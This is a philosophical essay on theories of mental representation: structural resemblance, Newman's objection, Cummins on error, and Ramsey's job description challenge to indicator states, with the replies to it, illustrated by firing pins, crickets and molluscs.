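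Shared structure can explain how a brain state might be like a ball or a valley without having its colour or shape. But shared structure is still symmetrical, since if the lines on a map match the roads, the roads also match the lines. The difference is that drivers use the map to navigate the roads, and people rarely do the reverse. Williams and Colling (2017), in *From symbols to icons*, make this reply by treating representation as a relation among three things: a vehicle, a target, and a system that uses the vehicle to coordinate its behaviour with the target. A map of London shares its structure with itself and countless other things, but a traveller on the way to King's Cross uses only its match with London. A resemblance theory therefore needs an account of use as well as structure.

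### Craik's models and Shepard's shapes

The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik had suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an animal might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. The animal could then try out several actions on the model and choose the best one before acting. Craik used "model" to mean any physical or chemical system whose parts are related to each other in a similar way to the parts of the process it imitates.

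One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of wheels and pulleys that looks nothing like the sea. Each pulley rises and falls in time with one regular component of the tide, such as the one due to the moon. A cord running over all the pulleys adds their movements and moves a pen. An operator sets the machine for a particular harbour, turns the handle, and reads off the heights of tides months ahead. In Craik's view, thinking has the same three stages: translating outside events into inner ones, letting the inner ones run, and translating the result back into action or expectation.

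In 1970 the American psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman tested for something similar. They asked people to judge how alike the outlines of 15 American states were, covering all 105 pairs once from the names alone and once with the outlines in front of them. The results were much the same, so pairs that seemed alike from memory generally looked alike on paper.

Shepard and Chipman proposed that the relations among the shapes match the relations among the inner states that stand for them, and called this match a *second-order isomorphism*. The inner state for a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the inner state for a rectangle than to the one for a flash of green light. The experiment did not identify the inner states, and someone who had memorised verbal descriptions of the outlines might have given similar answers. But it gave psychologists a way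 to look for likeness between mind and world without looking for pictures in the head.

### Reasoning with a stand-in

The philosopher Chris Swoyer gave a general account of such cases in 1991. He called them *structural representation* and thought they included several important kinds of mental representation. When a representation has the same structure as some phenomenon, a person can reason about the representation and draw conclusions about the phenomenon. Swoyer called this *surrogative reasoning*. Peirce had noticed the same thing about maps, since we can learn more from a map than the surveyor put in.

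*More about Error*, a chapter of Cummins's *Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (1996), describes how Galileo used geometry to reason about motion. He let vertical lengths represent time and horizontal lengths represent velocity, so that the area of a figure represents the distance a body travels. A body moving at a steady speed gives a rectangle, and one that speeds up uniformly from rest gives a right-angled triangle. If a ball starts from rest and reaches 20 metres per second after 10 seconds, the triangle has perpendicular sides of 10 and 20 and an area of 100, so the ball has travelled 100 metres. A ball moving at 20 metres per second for the whole 10 seconds would have travelled 200 metres, because the rectangle has twice the area. Both distances can be calculated from the figures without measuring how far a ball rolls.

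If the acceleration varies, the long side of the triangle becomes a curve. The area still represents the distance, but no one could compare such an area with others using the standard geometry of Galileo's day. A representation can therefore contain information that its user cannot extract.

Cummins had applied a related idea to computers in 1989, despite rejecting similarity as a basis for symbols. In his theory, the states of an adding machine represent numbers because the machine's transitions as a whole match addition. Pressing the keys for 2 and 3 leads to a display of 5, and every other pair within the machine's range also leads to its sum. The pattern of causes and effects among the states is like the pattern of sums, even though no single state is like a number. He called this *s-representation* ("s" for simulation), a term that Ramsey later adapted.

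### A worked example

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie 0, 2 and 7 kilometres along a straight road. An animal that uses the road has three internal states, in which one group of neurons fires 10, 14 or 24 times a second.

| Inner state | Town | Gap to the next state | Gap to the next town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | A, at 0 km | 4 Hz | 2 km |
| 14 Hz | B, at 2 km | 10 Hz | 5 km |
| 24 Hz | C, at 7 km | | |

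A firing rate is nothing like a town, but the gaps between the rates are in the same proportion as the gaps between the towns, since 4/10 = 2/5. Mathematicians describe the match as a *homomorphism*. Let V be the set of inner states and O the set of objects, and let R be a relation among the states that corresponds to a relation S among the objects. A mapping *f* from V to O is a homomorphism for these relations if:

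whenever R(v₁, …, vₙ) holds, S(f(v₁), …, f(vₙ)) also holds

In the example, the mapping from firing rates to positions on the road is f(v) = (v − 10)/2, which takes 10 to 0, 14 to 2 and 24 to 7. The relations that it preserves are ratios of gaps. For any four states, where v₃ and v₄ differ and the others may repeat:

|v₁ − v₂| / |v₃ − v₄| = |f(v₁) − f(v₂)| / |f(v₃) − f(v₄)|

If the animal's brain uses the states in line with this mapping, it can learn a good deal about the road from the firing rates alone. The rate for B lies between the other two, so B lies between A and C. The journey from B to C is two and a half times as long as from A to B, so an animal that has just walked from A to B, and has only enough strength left to walk twice that distance, should not set off for C. It can work this out even if it has never compared the two stages of the road directly.

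The states do not give distances in kilometres, but if the animal also has some measure of one stage, it can work out the others. If A and B are 2 km apart, a difference of 2 Hz corresponds to 1 km, so C must be 5 km beyond B and 7 km from A. Ratios between the rates do not mean anything either. The rate for C is 2.4 times the rate for A, but C is not 2.4 times as far along the road, because A is at zero. The Fahrenheit scale has the same limitation, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. *More about Error* uses the scale to illustrate what Cummins called *forced errors*, the mistakes that a system cannot avoid because its scheme of representation cannot represent the matter correctly. A zoologist who knows about voles but mistakes one for a mouse makes an *unforced* error.

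The direction of the mapping matters because reasoning from the states to the towns is safe only if relations carry over in that direction. If *f* ran only from towns to states, every relation on the road would have a counterpart among the firing rates, but some relation among the rates might have no counterpart on the road. An *isomorphism* is stronger than a homomorphism because it pairs the members of two sets one to one, with none left over on either side, and preserves relations both ways. The three states are isomorphic to the three towns with respect to the ratios of gaps. If a fourth town had no matching state, the isomorphism would fail, but the homomorphism from the states to the towns would remain, and the animal could still infer everything it can now about A, B and C.

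Real maps are often not even homomorphic to what they represent, because mapmakers deliberately omit some features and distort others. Representations in the brain presumably fall short too. In 2004 Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie proposed a looser definition. One system has a *second-order resemblance* to another if at least some of its members correspond one to one with members of the other, and at least some relations among them correspond to relations in the other, so that whenever one of these relations holds, its counterpart holds among the corresponding members. If the representing system's relations are physical, such as differences in firing rate, O'Brien and Opie called the match *structural resemblance*. They wanted a resemblance that could affect what a brain does, and neurons can respond to differences in firing rate.

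Suppose the state for C drifts from 24 to 30 Hz. The gaps between the states are then 4 and 16 Hz, and their ratio no longer matches that of the distances along the road. An animal that relied on the gaps would expect C to be 8 km beyond B instead of 5. But the states are still in the same order as the towns, and the state for B is still nearer to A's than to C's. By O'Brien and Opie's definition the states still resemble the towns, though less fully than before.

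### Newman's objection

The animal's three states also match many things besides these towns. Three rooms at 18, 20 and 25 degrees Celsius have temperature gaps of 2 and 5 degrees. Three bells that ring at 3.00, 3.04 and 3.14 have gaps of 4 and 10 minutes. The states match any three values of the form *a*, *a* + 2*k* and *a* + 7*k*, where *k* is not zero, whether they are distances, temperatures, times or weights. If sharing this structure were enough for representation, the state at 14 Hz would represent town B, the second bell and the room at 20 degrees.

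The mathematician Max Newman had made a more damaging point in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), a reply to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman accepted Russell's notion of structure and illustrated it with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join the dots of those who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, though the dots need not look like people and the lines do not resemble acquaintance.

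Newman then pointed out that we say almost nothing about a collection if we say it has a certain structure without saying which relation gives it that structure. If the collection has enough members, we can find relations among them that produce any structure we like. We therefore learn only how many things the outside world contains from the claim that it has structure W under some relation or other.

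The same trick works on the animal's inner states. We can number a teapot, the moon and the French Revolution 0, 2 and 7, and define the "separation" of any two as the difference between their numbers. The separations are in the same ratios as the gaps between the firing rates, so the states are isomorphic to these three things. We can also renumber the original towns so that the 10 Hz state corresponds to C, the 14 Hz state to A and the 24 Hz state to B. Renumbering can produce any of the six possible pairings of states with towns.

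Dismissing "separation" as a list somebody made up does not solve the problem, because genuine relations can be just as useless. Newman considered this reply. He called a relation *fictitious* if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he granted that one might try to exclude such relations. But he also imagined four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a made-up relation that links *a* to each of the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is real and links exactly the same pairs. York, Oxford and Northampton provide an English version of the towns example. Their names have 4, 6 and 11 letters, so the gaps are 2 and 5, and the animal's three states match them exactly in length of name.

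Nobody thinks the states represent how long those names are. But to exclude the relation we would have to call it trivial, and Newman saw no way for Russell to separate trivial relations from important ones when he claimed to know only which things they link. Newman concluded that we must have direct knowledge of at least one relation in the outside world, such as events being next to each other in space and time. Russell's theory then loses much of its appeal, since the world's structure is no longer all we know about it.

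A theory of mental representation can grant that we know the distances between towns, but it must explain why distance, rather than temperature or length of name, is the relation that counts for this animal. If a scientist chooses the relation, the content is derived from the scientist. O'Brien and Opie's requirement that the relations be physical helps only with the vehicles, because it excludes made-up relations among firing rates but not odd relations among towns. Many later philosophers, including most of those whom Artiga (2026) lists as defenders of structural representation, answer that only a correspondence the system exploits can count.

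### Error as a mismatch

Cummins began his 1996 account of representation with error, explaining that he was "tired of the disjunction problem". His main example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead. To evaluate a move, the program needs a description of the board as it would stand after a certain series of moves. It builds a description of a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move. The description is accurate of the stalemate, but the program has applied it to another position. In Cummins's terms, the content of the description is the stalemate, its target is the position after the moves, and error is a mismatch between content and target.

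The theory therefore has to say what determines content and what determines targets. Cummins explained content by isomorphism, so that a description represents the arrangements that share its structure. He explained targets by function. He called a mechanism an *intender* if its function is to represent some particular thing. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program will treat any description stored there as a description of the current board. The variable's function and the actual positions of the pieces together determine the target, even if the stored description is of a different arrangement.

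The same state can therefore be correct in one part of a system and a mistake in another. After Pavlov's dog learns to expect food when it hears a bell, the bell produces a state in the dog that represents food. That state is correct in a mechanism for representing what the dog expects, but it would be an error in a mechanism for representing the sound the dog is hearing.

Error also differs from falsehood. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that pronounceable non-words also make letters easier to recognise. A student who has learned both facts but remembers only the one about words may choose it in an exam that asks for the best description of the effect. Her answer is true, but it is wrong because it leaves out the non-words. A mathematician who writes down a false supposition in a proof by contradiction has made no error, because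 the proof requires it.

Dretske's account of error also relies on function, but he uses function to determine content. The frog's cell misrepresents a pellet because its function is to indicate flies. Cummins thought that Dretske's 1986 definition came close to describing targets, and that Dretske had mistaken them for contents. He had reservations because the definition was about indicating, which he thought was not the function of most representations, and because it gave functions to types of state, whereas only a particular use of a state has a target.

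The difference shows up if the animal moves to another road, where three towns lie at 0, 5 and 7 km, but keeps using its old states. On Cummins's account, their content hasn't changed. They still fit the old road, so the animal will expect the second stage to be two and a half times as long as the first, when it is less than half as long. This mismatch specifies how the states are wrong, and so explains why the animal stops at B to rest before a long walk that it does not have to make. Saying only that the states have failed in their function would not explain this. Dretske can say something similar about simpler cases, since a faulty fuel gauge can be wrong by a litre or by half a tank.

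Cummins had a further reason for separating content from function. *More about Error* distinguishes a representation's accuracy from its *effectiveness*, which is how well it serves the system that uses it. A field mouse wastes a little energy if it mistakes a crow for a hawk, but it may die if it makes the opposite mistake. Since crows are much more common than hawks, a quick recognition system that raises many false alarms could serve mice better than a slow one that makes fewer mistakes. This comparison requires a standard of accuracy that does not depend on what is good for mice. Theories based on evolutionary function identify a state's content with what the state was applied to on the occasions that explain why the mechanism using it survived. Cummins objected that this defines content by use. Williams and Colling also say that maps are better or worse according to their practical utility,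 yet they describe a map of London that is too accurate and detailed to help anyone get around, which by Cummins's distinction makes it accurate but ineffective.

From this Cummins concluded that error is possible only if a representation's content is intrinsic to it, independent of its use and of its causal role in the system. This makes his theory especially vulnerable to Newman's objection. If the three states represent whatever shares their structure under any relation at all, they fit the towns on the second road as well as those on the first, because some relation among those towns will have the right structure. The states could then never misrepresent a target with three members. Error is possible only if the target is the towns *as ordered by distance*. But then the intender has to supply that relation, and something about the animal's use of its states has to explain why it supplies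 distance rather than another relation.

*Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006), by the philosopher Andreas Bartels, accepts this division of labour. Bartels holds that a homomorphism makes one thing only a *potential* representation of another, and that a separate mechanism, either causal or intentional, picks out the actual target. This mechanism also explains why representation isn't symmetric, since it connects a map to a valley but not the valley to the map. Pero and Suarez (2016) doubt that the mathematics can support Bartels's account. They examine several kinds of structure-preserving mapping and argue that each fails to account for at least one form of inaccurate representation. A map can be inaccurate because it leaves out a village or because it includes an invented one, and a mapping loose enough to allow for both may preserve very little structure.

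Millikan also combines function with shared structure. In her theory, the users of a representation have evolved to rely on its corresponding to the world in a certain way. She treats isomorphism as the basic relation of representing and uses function to allow for error. Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, questions whether the isomorphism adds anything substantive to her theory, given that one exists between any two sets of the same size. If function has to select the right one, perhaps function alone determines the content. In the towns example, however, function may explain why the animal's states are supposed to match the road by distance, but not how the animal can tell, without having compared the two stages of the road, that the second is longer. For that it needs firing rates whose gaps are in the right proportion.

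## Ramsey's case against indicators, 2003–2007, and the replies

Dretske and Cummins disagreed about what gives an inner state its content. The American philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state has to do inside a system to count as a representation at all. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he had asked researchers who built artificial neural networks how their units functioned as representations. They often shrugged and asked what else the units could be doing. When Ramsey published his doubts in 1997, the philosopher William Bechtel pointed out that the arguments, if they worked, would count against many other theories too. Bechtel meant this as an objection, but Ramsey concluded that the problem was widespread. He pursued it in a 2003 article, "Are Receptors Representations?", and a 2007 book.

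### The job description challenge

*Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey 2007) developed the *job description challenge*, the demand that theorists explain how a physical state functions as a representation inside the system that contains it. Sprevak (2011), reviewing the book, finds three conditions in the job description. The state must be capable of having original content. It must interact causally with other states of the system. And its content must be relevant to how the system works, or at least to our best explanation of how it works. Ramsey's arguments depend mostly on the last condition. A novel that props open a door has content and holds the door in place, but it fails this condition because its content has nothing to do with why the door stays open.

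Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, identifies two constraints that Ramsey places on any answer to the challenge. The first is that the scientific notion of representation must overlap with the ordinary one. If a biologist calls an organ a pump, we expect it to move a fluid, and if a neuroscientist calls a brain state a representation, we should be able to expect something of it too. Ramsey's everyday examples of representations include maps, books, hand signals and the positions of compass needles. The second is that the standard must not be so strict that it excludes states we usefully describe as representations, or so loose that nearly everything qualifies. Grush (2008), reviewing *Representation Reconsidered*, explains that a loose standard is tempting because we can describe almost any system as representing things. We never strictly have to,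 so the description is justified only if it explains something that we would otherwise miss.

### Receptors and the firing pin

Ramsey uses *receptor* for a state that people call a representation because some condition reliably triggers it. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and neuroscientists routinely say that such cells represent edges. Ramsey's other examples include the fly-detecting cells of frogs and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap when an insect touches it.

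Ramsey thought this standard far too loose. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but we don't normally say its job is to represent them. If responding reliably were enough to make something a representation, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that thinking involves states triggered by particular conditions. Ramsey called this a "remarkably boring thesis".

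His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A state functions as a representation in a system only if its having content helps to explain what it does there.
2. A receptor does two things: it responds reliably to some condition, and it causes something further to happen.
3. The firing pin of a gun does both, and we can explain everything it does without giving it content.
4. It makes no difference if a designer, learning or natural selection gave a state its place because it responds to that condition. The gunmaker gave the firing pin its place for the same reason.
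5. So a state can be a receptor, and owe its place to that fact, without functioning as a representation.
6. Neuroscientists have no better reason than this for calling many states representations.
7. So they have not shown that those states function as representations, and they could call them relays without losing any explanation.

A gun's firing pin seems to meet both of Dretske's requirements, but nobody thinks that it represents the trigger as pulled. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin moves forward and strikes the cartridge. Its movement makes it very probable that someone has pulled the trigger, so it indicates that. It also owes its place in the gun to this connection, because the gunmaker installed a pin whose movement depends on the trigger, and one that moved at random would be useless. But as Ramsey put it, the information the pin carries "is not relevant to the job it performs".

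Some pistols also have a small tab that rises when there is a cartridge in the chamber. The gunmaker chose both the tab and the pin because of what their positions depend on. But the shooter uses the tab as a sign of the cartridge, looking at it to find out whether the gun is loaded, and may then decide to unload it. Nothing in the gun uses the pin to find out about the trigger, because the pin only has to hit the cartridge at the right time.

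Ramsey illustrated the same distinction with a tree. A man plants it beside his porch because he knows it will cast shade there on sunny afternoons. He has chosen the tree because of a lawful dependence between the sun, the tree and the shade, but he does not use it to learn anything. He could also mark the ground and read the time from the shadow, as on a sundial. The dependence would be the same, but he would then be using the shadow as a sign.

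### Why a function does not close the gap

Dretske's account requires that a state have the function of indicating something. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* sets out Ramsey's two main objections to it. One is that a malfunction is not necessarily a misrepresentation. If someone drops a gun with a worn mechanism, the jolt can throw the firing pin forward and fire the cartridge. The pin has then malfunctioned, but it has not misrepresented whether the trigger was pulled. Dretske wanted functions to explain how a state can be wrong about the world. Ramsey replied that they explain only how a state can fail to perform its function, and that such a failure is a misrepresentation only if the function was to represent something. Dretske would therefore need an independent account of what it is for a state to have that function.

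The other objection is that Dretske falsely assumed that if a system recruits a component because it carries information, carrying information becomes the component's function. The shade tree is a counterexample, because the man chose it for a dependence that carries information but wanted it only to block the sun. Dretske's thermostat seems to be like the gun, since its switch needs only the metal strip to move.

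In Dretske's example, a rat's inner state C came to control its paw because C indicates a light. This case is harder to dismiss, but Ramsey can accept the whole history and still say that C is now a link between the light and the paw. The history explains why the link is there, just as the gunmaker's reasons explain why the firing pin is there. To show that C is a sign, Dretske would have to find something in the rat that uses C to keep track of the light, without putting a little reader in the rat's head.

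Ramsey thought such a use was possible. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson reports Ramsey's suggestion that a signal from a receptor functions as a representation when it takes part in learning or inference, because the information it carries then helps to explain the behaviour. This is close to Dretske's view, which also gave learning a special place, but the two differ over whether being installed by learning is enough to make a state a representation. A state used in inference does more than trigger the next event in a causal chain. For example, the shooter who sees the raised tab can combine what it shows with her belief that a child is in the house, and infer that she should unload the gun.

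### Two charges that are easy to confuse

One objection to indicators is that they have only minimal content, amounting to no more than their dependence on their causes. A different objection is that an indicator plays no representational role, whatever its content. Suppose Dretske could prove that a farmer's inner state means exactly "cow", and not "cow or horse" or "something has set me off". That would answer the first objection, but the state might still do nothing except cause the farmer to fetch a milking stool when there is a cow.

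Ramsey makes the second charge in his own summaries of his case. In the preface to his book, he writes that many supposed representations are relay circuits or causal mediators, and that we could drop talk of their content without any real explanatory loss. He begins the chapter on indicators, *The receptor notion and its problems* (Ramsey 2007), by saying that the receptor notion fails the job description challenge and does not improve our understanding of the systems that supposedly use it. When he calls the notion "too weak" in the preface, he means too weak to explain anything. According to Sprevak, Ramsey says explicitly that he does not challenge the receptor notion as a theory of content.

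The charge of minimal content appears when others restate the argument. In Rupert's version, if a theory assigns content on the basis of relations that occur throughout nature, that content isn't distinctively representational. Sprevak similarly uses the firing pin to argue that correlation is not enough for content and so cannot determine it. This claim is stronger than Ramsey needs. He can allow that the pin's movement means that someone has pulled the trigger, as smoke means fire, and still deny that this meaning helps to fire the gun.

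The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin do make the charge about content, and in a stronger form. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2012) they argued that covariation is not content, so a theory that starts from covariation faces what they call the "hard problem of content". They deny that bits of the world indicate other bits. According to Rupert, they also require that anything with content present its object in a particular way. The names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to the planet Venus, but a man who doesn't know this may refuse an invitation to look at Hesperus at five in the morning and accept one to look at Phosphorus. Covariation cannot explain the difference, since both of his inner states covary with Venus.

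Rupert answers that the man has two inner symbols for Venus, which connect differently to his other symbols. Only one is linked to the symbols for "visible in the morning", and this explains what he says without a further kind of meaning. Rupert also thinks that Dretske was entitled to define "indicates" in terms of probability, as scientists define their own terms, and to judge the definition by the explanations it led to. This is a fair defence of indication as a technical notion, but it does not answer Ramsey's charge, because a well-defined relation can also hold between a trigger and a firing pin.

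### Replies that add something to the indicator

Three of Ramsey's critics more or less accept that a bare indicator is not a representation. They deny premise 6 and say that neuroscientists have evidence beyond reliable responses.

Sprevak builds his reply on Ramsey's own distinction between having content and functioning as a representation. An indicator relation may fix what a state is about, while the state's wider use makes it a representation. Ramsey accepts that a state represents if it is an element in an inner model that a system uses in place of the world (an S-representation), and Sprevak sees no reason why a receptor could not be such an element. In neuroscientists' accounts, edge-detecting cells do not work in isolation. Their activity contributes to a model of the scene in front of the animal, and the animal succeeds because the activity is a good stand-in for the real edges.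 The model's elements could get their content from what causes them, even if the model as a whole guides reasoning by its structure.

If Sprevak is right, Ramsey cannot deny that a whole class of brain states are representations just because they are receptors. But Sprevak also concedes Ramsey's main point about the firing pin, because the cells now count as representations because of their place in a model, not their sensitivity to edges. Each claim that a receptor represents something would need evidence that the brain uses it as a stand-in. If an edge cell's activity simply led to an eye movement, the cell would count only as a relay.

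Rupert accepts that informational relations and an acquired function are not enough to make a detector a mental representation, and he sets three further conditions. A detector is a mental representation if (a) it belongs to a cognitive architecture, an organised system that produces intelligent behaviour; (b) it helps to guide behaviour towards the thing it tracks; and (c) it plays this part because of processes distinctive of cognition, such as learning from errors. Suppose a woman has an inner state that tracks her acquaintance John. It helps her to greet him by name and to bring him a book he once asked to borrow. If she says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, the same state explains her mistake. We could fit both cases by saying that the state means "John or Tom", but this would be like drawing a curve through every stray point on a graph, and it would probably predict her later behaviour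 less well.

Rupert also argues that Ramsey's reasoning would rule out most of science. Electrostatic forces help to explain how cells copy DNA into RNA, but the same forces act in rocks and clouds. If a part could not have a distinctive role because its ingredients occur elsewhere, then biology and every other science except fundamental physics would have no legitimate parts. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that, because indication is everywhere, nothing built out of it can represent. Premise 3 is more modest, since the firing pin shows only that indication *can* occur without representation, and so that something else must make the difference. Ramsey told Rupert that he was less worried about shared ingredients than about shared roles, since indicators seem to play the same mediating role in brains as in guns.

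On the shade tree, Rupert replies that Ramsey looked for the representation in the wrong place, since Dretske never said that the tree represents anything. In Rupert's version, the man once felt hot, moved under a tree and found relief, which strengthened the link between an inner detector of coolness and moving into shade. That detector acquired content, and much later it helped him decide where to plant. The inner state does more than the tree because it enters into planning.

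That last feature seems to matter more than the man's learning history. Suppose a puff of air in the eye regularly follows a tone, and a person comes to blink at the tone. Some state in her brain now tracks the tone, belongs to an intelligent system and has its effect because of learning, but it may do nothing except close her eyelids. Rupert could say that a blink is not intelligent behaviour. But his best example, the edge-detecting cells, also suggests that the last feature matters more than learning. Seeing edges lets a person see a table, which she can then put a cup on or push against the door to keep out an intruder. The cells contribute to all these actions without being tied to any particular one.

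Akagi denies premise 6 on different grounds. He agrees that it would be absurd to say that firing pins represent triggers, but points out that cognitive scientists don't say this, so they must be following a more restrictive rule than the one Ramsey attributes to them. Akagi suggests that they call a state a representation only if some condition reliably causes it *and* it belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. To see something as an organism, in his sense, is to attribute goals and behaviour to it, and to believe that internal mechanisms produce the behaviour and that the behaviour serves the goals.

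Frogs clearly fit this description, guns do not, and Herbert falls in between. Herbert was a robot that wandered around a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, collecting empty drink cans. People find it natural to say that Herbert was looking for cans, but they are unsure whether it really had goals, and similarly unsure whether it represented the cans. Goals also help determine what a state represents. A frog's cells respond to both flies and pellets, but only flies matter to its goal of feeding, so we say that the cells represent flies. Talk of representation is useful because it distinguishes what a part does for the organism from its side effects, such as the edge-detecting cells using up glucose whenever they fire.

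This is a persuasive account of how scientists talk, but it does not show that they are right to talk that way. Akagi says his proposal is compatible with a deeper theory that justifies the practice and with one that does not. Ramsey's question was about the states themselves. If we put a mechanism like a gun's into a frog, a touch on the skin could release a tiny hammer that made a leg kick. The frog's goals would let us describe the hammer as a touch detector, even though it would work exactly as the hammer in a gun does.

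### Crickets, moths and molluscs

Other critics defend the indicator as it stands. They deny premise 4 because they think a state with the right history has content that explains something, even if the state leads to a single fixed response.

Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* relies on a well-studied example. Bats hunt crickets at night by sending out ultrasound and listening for the echoes. The cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* has eardrums on its front legs, each serving 60 to 70 sensory cells. About a quarter of these cells respond best to high frequencies, and they excite a nerve cell called AN2. A bat's ultrasound causes AN2 to fire, and this firing is both necessary and sufficient to make a flying cricket steer away. Artiga thinks AN2's firing represents a bat as fully as a belief could, and that it is false if there is no bat nearby.

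Artiga argues that this content explains the cricket's behaviour on three accounts of how content explains. He says it meets Dretske's standard because AN2 came to control steering as a result of the correlation between its firing and bats. Dretske himself excluded inborn states, arguing that a moth would keep fleeing from a signal even if that signal had recently come to mean a mate instead of a bat. Artiga replies that the same is true of learned behaviour if the change is recent enough, since learning also takes time. He says the content meets Shea's standard because the cricket's success in avoiding bats depends on its using the correlations between its inner states and the world.

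The third account is Ramsey's own. He accepts that the states passed between the parts of a calculating machine are representations, because we cannot understand how the machine adds unless its states stand for numbers. Artiga says that we likewise cannot understand how a cricket avoids predators unless AN2's firing stands for bats. But the cases differ because numbers are abstract and cannot cause anything, so a machine can add only through states that stand for them. A bat can affect a cricket directly through sound, and we can describe the whole causal chain from bat to turn without mentioning what AN2 stands for.

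Artiga's best argument against this "purely causal" description uses a case of failure. Pest controllers catch clothes moths with traps that give off the scent of a female. A male flies to the trap although no female is there, so no female can be among the causes of his flight. Artiga says we understand what the male is doing only if something in him represents a female. We could say instead that the scent attracts him because it led his ancestors to females. Artiga replies that this isn't a rival explanation, because if theories such as Dretske's are right, having content just *is* having such a history and such correlations.

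The dropped gun suggests that this proves too little. The gun goes off although nobody has pulled the trigger, so no pull can be among the causes. We can explain the accident by saying that the jolt moved the pin, and that the pin is where it is because trigger pulls normally move it. Nobody adds that the pin represented a pull. If the moth's case is different, its history and correlations cannot explain the difference, because the gun has both.

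Artiga also argues that treating AN2's activity as a representation has helped research. It led scientists to ask which pattern of firing carries the message, and they found that rapid bursts predict the cricket's turns and isolated spikes do not. This is a real discovery, but an engineer could also ask how hard a firing pin must strike to set off a cartridge, and that question doesn't require treating the strike as a representation.

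Ganson has a better way of separating receptors from firing pins. Some molluscs snap their shells shut when a shadow falls on them, because a shadow may mean a predator. Suppose, with invented figures, that predators cast 60 of every 100 shadows in the molluscs' home waters. If the molluscs then invade a bay that has no predators, all 100 closings are false alarms. Shadows still set off the light-sensitive cells, and the cells still close the shell, so the cells' causal role hasn't changed. But they no longer carry information about predators, because a shadow no longer makes a predator more probable. That loss explains why closing no longer helps the animal. Ganson concludes that the information explains the *success* of the response, even though the response would occur without it.

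Ganson compares two ways that plants use light. A leaf uses light as fuel to make sugar, and would do so whatever the light indicated. Other proteins in the same plant respond to the return of light each morning, which indicates the length of the night and therefore the season. Flower growers exploit this response by using lamps to make plants bloom out of season. The lamps still trigger flowering, but their light no longer indicates the time of year. The contrast between these two uses of light comes close to the distinction Ramsey drew with his tree. Like the leaf making sugar, the tree on the porch does its work whatever the sunshine indicates, so Ganson's test rightly excludes it.

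Ganson says that information makes no difference to whether a gun achieves its purpose, so the firing pin fails the test as well. This is doubtful. When a hunter is on open ground, a pull on the trigger makes it very probable that he wants to shoot, and so does the movement of the pin. If he walks into thick brush where twigs keep catching the trigger, most of the shots will be accidents. The trigger still moves the pin and the pin still fires the cartridge, but the pin's movement no longer correlates with his wanting to shoot, and this explains why firing no longer serves his purpose. Ganson would answer that the pin never had the additional job of carrying information about the hunter. But he and Ramsey disagree about whether the mollusc's cells have that additional job or only the job of closing the shell at useful times.

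Ganson's treatment of the pupil raises the same difficulty. When the pupil narrows in bright light, the brightness is the condition it has to match, not a cue to anything further, so there is no correlation to remove while leaving the causes alone. Ganson still counts the signal from the eye as a representation, because it connects a sender with a receiver, as an animal's alarm call does, and he wants one explanation for all such reflexes. However, a firing pin also connects a sender with a receiver. It lacks an evolutionary history, but a history of selection was not supposed to be enough to make something a representation.

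### States that direct action

Ward extends the challenge to states that shape what a system does, such as intentions and motor commands. Nearly all the familiar examples in the debate, such as fly detectors and edge detectors, concern how the world is. But people also use representations to guide action, as when a builder follows a blueprint or a traveller stands on the footprints painted in an airport scanner.

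Just as a receptor reliably responds to one condition, some states reliably bring about one behaviour. Ward thinks these are not representations either. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but it does not represent the command "contract". Similarly, the heart sends oxygen round the body without representing a command to deliver it. Ward mentions an answer suggested by Carolyn Price's work, that a state has the content of a command if the movement it produces serves different purposes on different occasions. Ward objects that a bacterium's tail may move it towards food at one time and away from danger at another, even if the bacterium is very simple inside.

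Ward proposes instead that a directive state is a representation if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and is decouplable from any one behaviour, meaning that it could bring the outcome about through different behaviours, even if it never does. For example, a state of the premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements, can lead a monkey to grasp an object from different starting positions or with different fingers, depending on the object's shape. Attributing the content "grasp it" to the state explains how the monkey gets the same result in such varied conditions. The contribution has to be specific because many states merely make an action possible. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person upright while she throws a ball, but they don't represent throwing.

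By this standard the firing pin represents nothing, because it can produce only one result, in only one way. The standard is not especially high, though, since a heating controller that uses a gas boiler or a heat pump, whichever is cheaper that day, appears to meet it. Ward takes no position on receptors, but her proposal has an advantage over most of the replies to Ramsey, because it distinguishes representations from relays by what the state can do now.

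### How much of the objection survives

Ramsey went on to suggest that many current theories in cognitive science, including those built on neural networks, do not posit representations at all. His argument about receptors doesn't support such a broad claim. As Grush says, the brain may perform some tasks with representations and others without them, and may even be able to perform a single task either way. Sprevak and Rupert describe ways in which a receptor could become a representation, and Ramsey himself allowed for one when he mentioned learning and inference. The charge of minimal content adds little, because it depends on a theory of content that Dretske's defenders reject and Ramsey's case doesn't need it.

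Premise 5 survives. It holds that indicating a condition, and owing one's place to that fact, are not together enough to make a state a representation. Anyone who says that an indicator represents must also point to something the system does with it that a relay could not do. The cricket's AN2 is the weakest candidate, since no one has described it doing anything except turning the cricket away. The rat is a better candidate. If the light stops predicting food, the rat will normally stop pressing after a while, so the link between C and the paw can still be corrected, unlike the link between a firing pin and a cartridge. The edge-detecting cells have the strongest claim because their output can be used for so many purposes, but they have that claim as parts of a larger system for seeing tables and doors.

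## Ramsey's simulation account of icons, 2007

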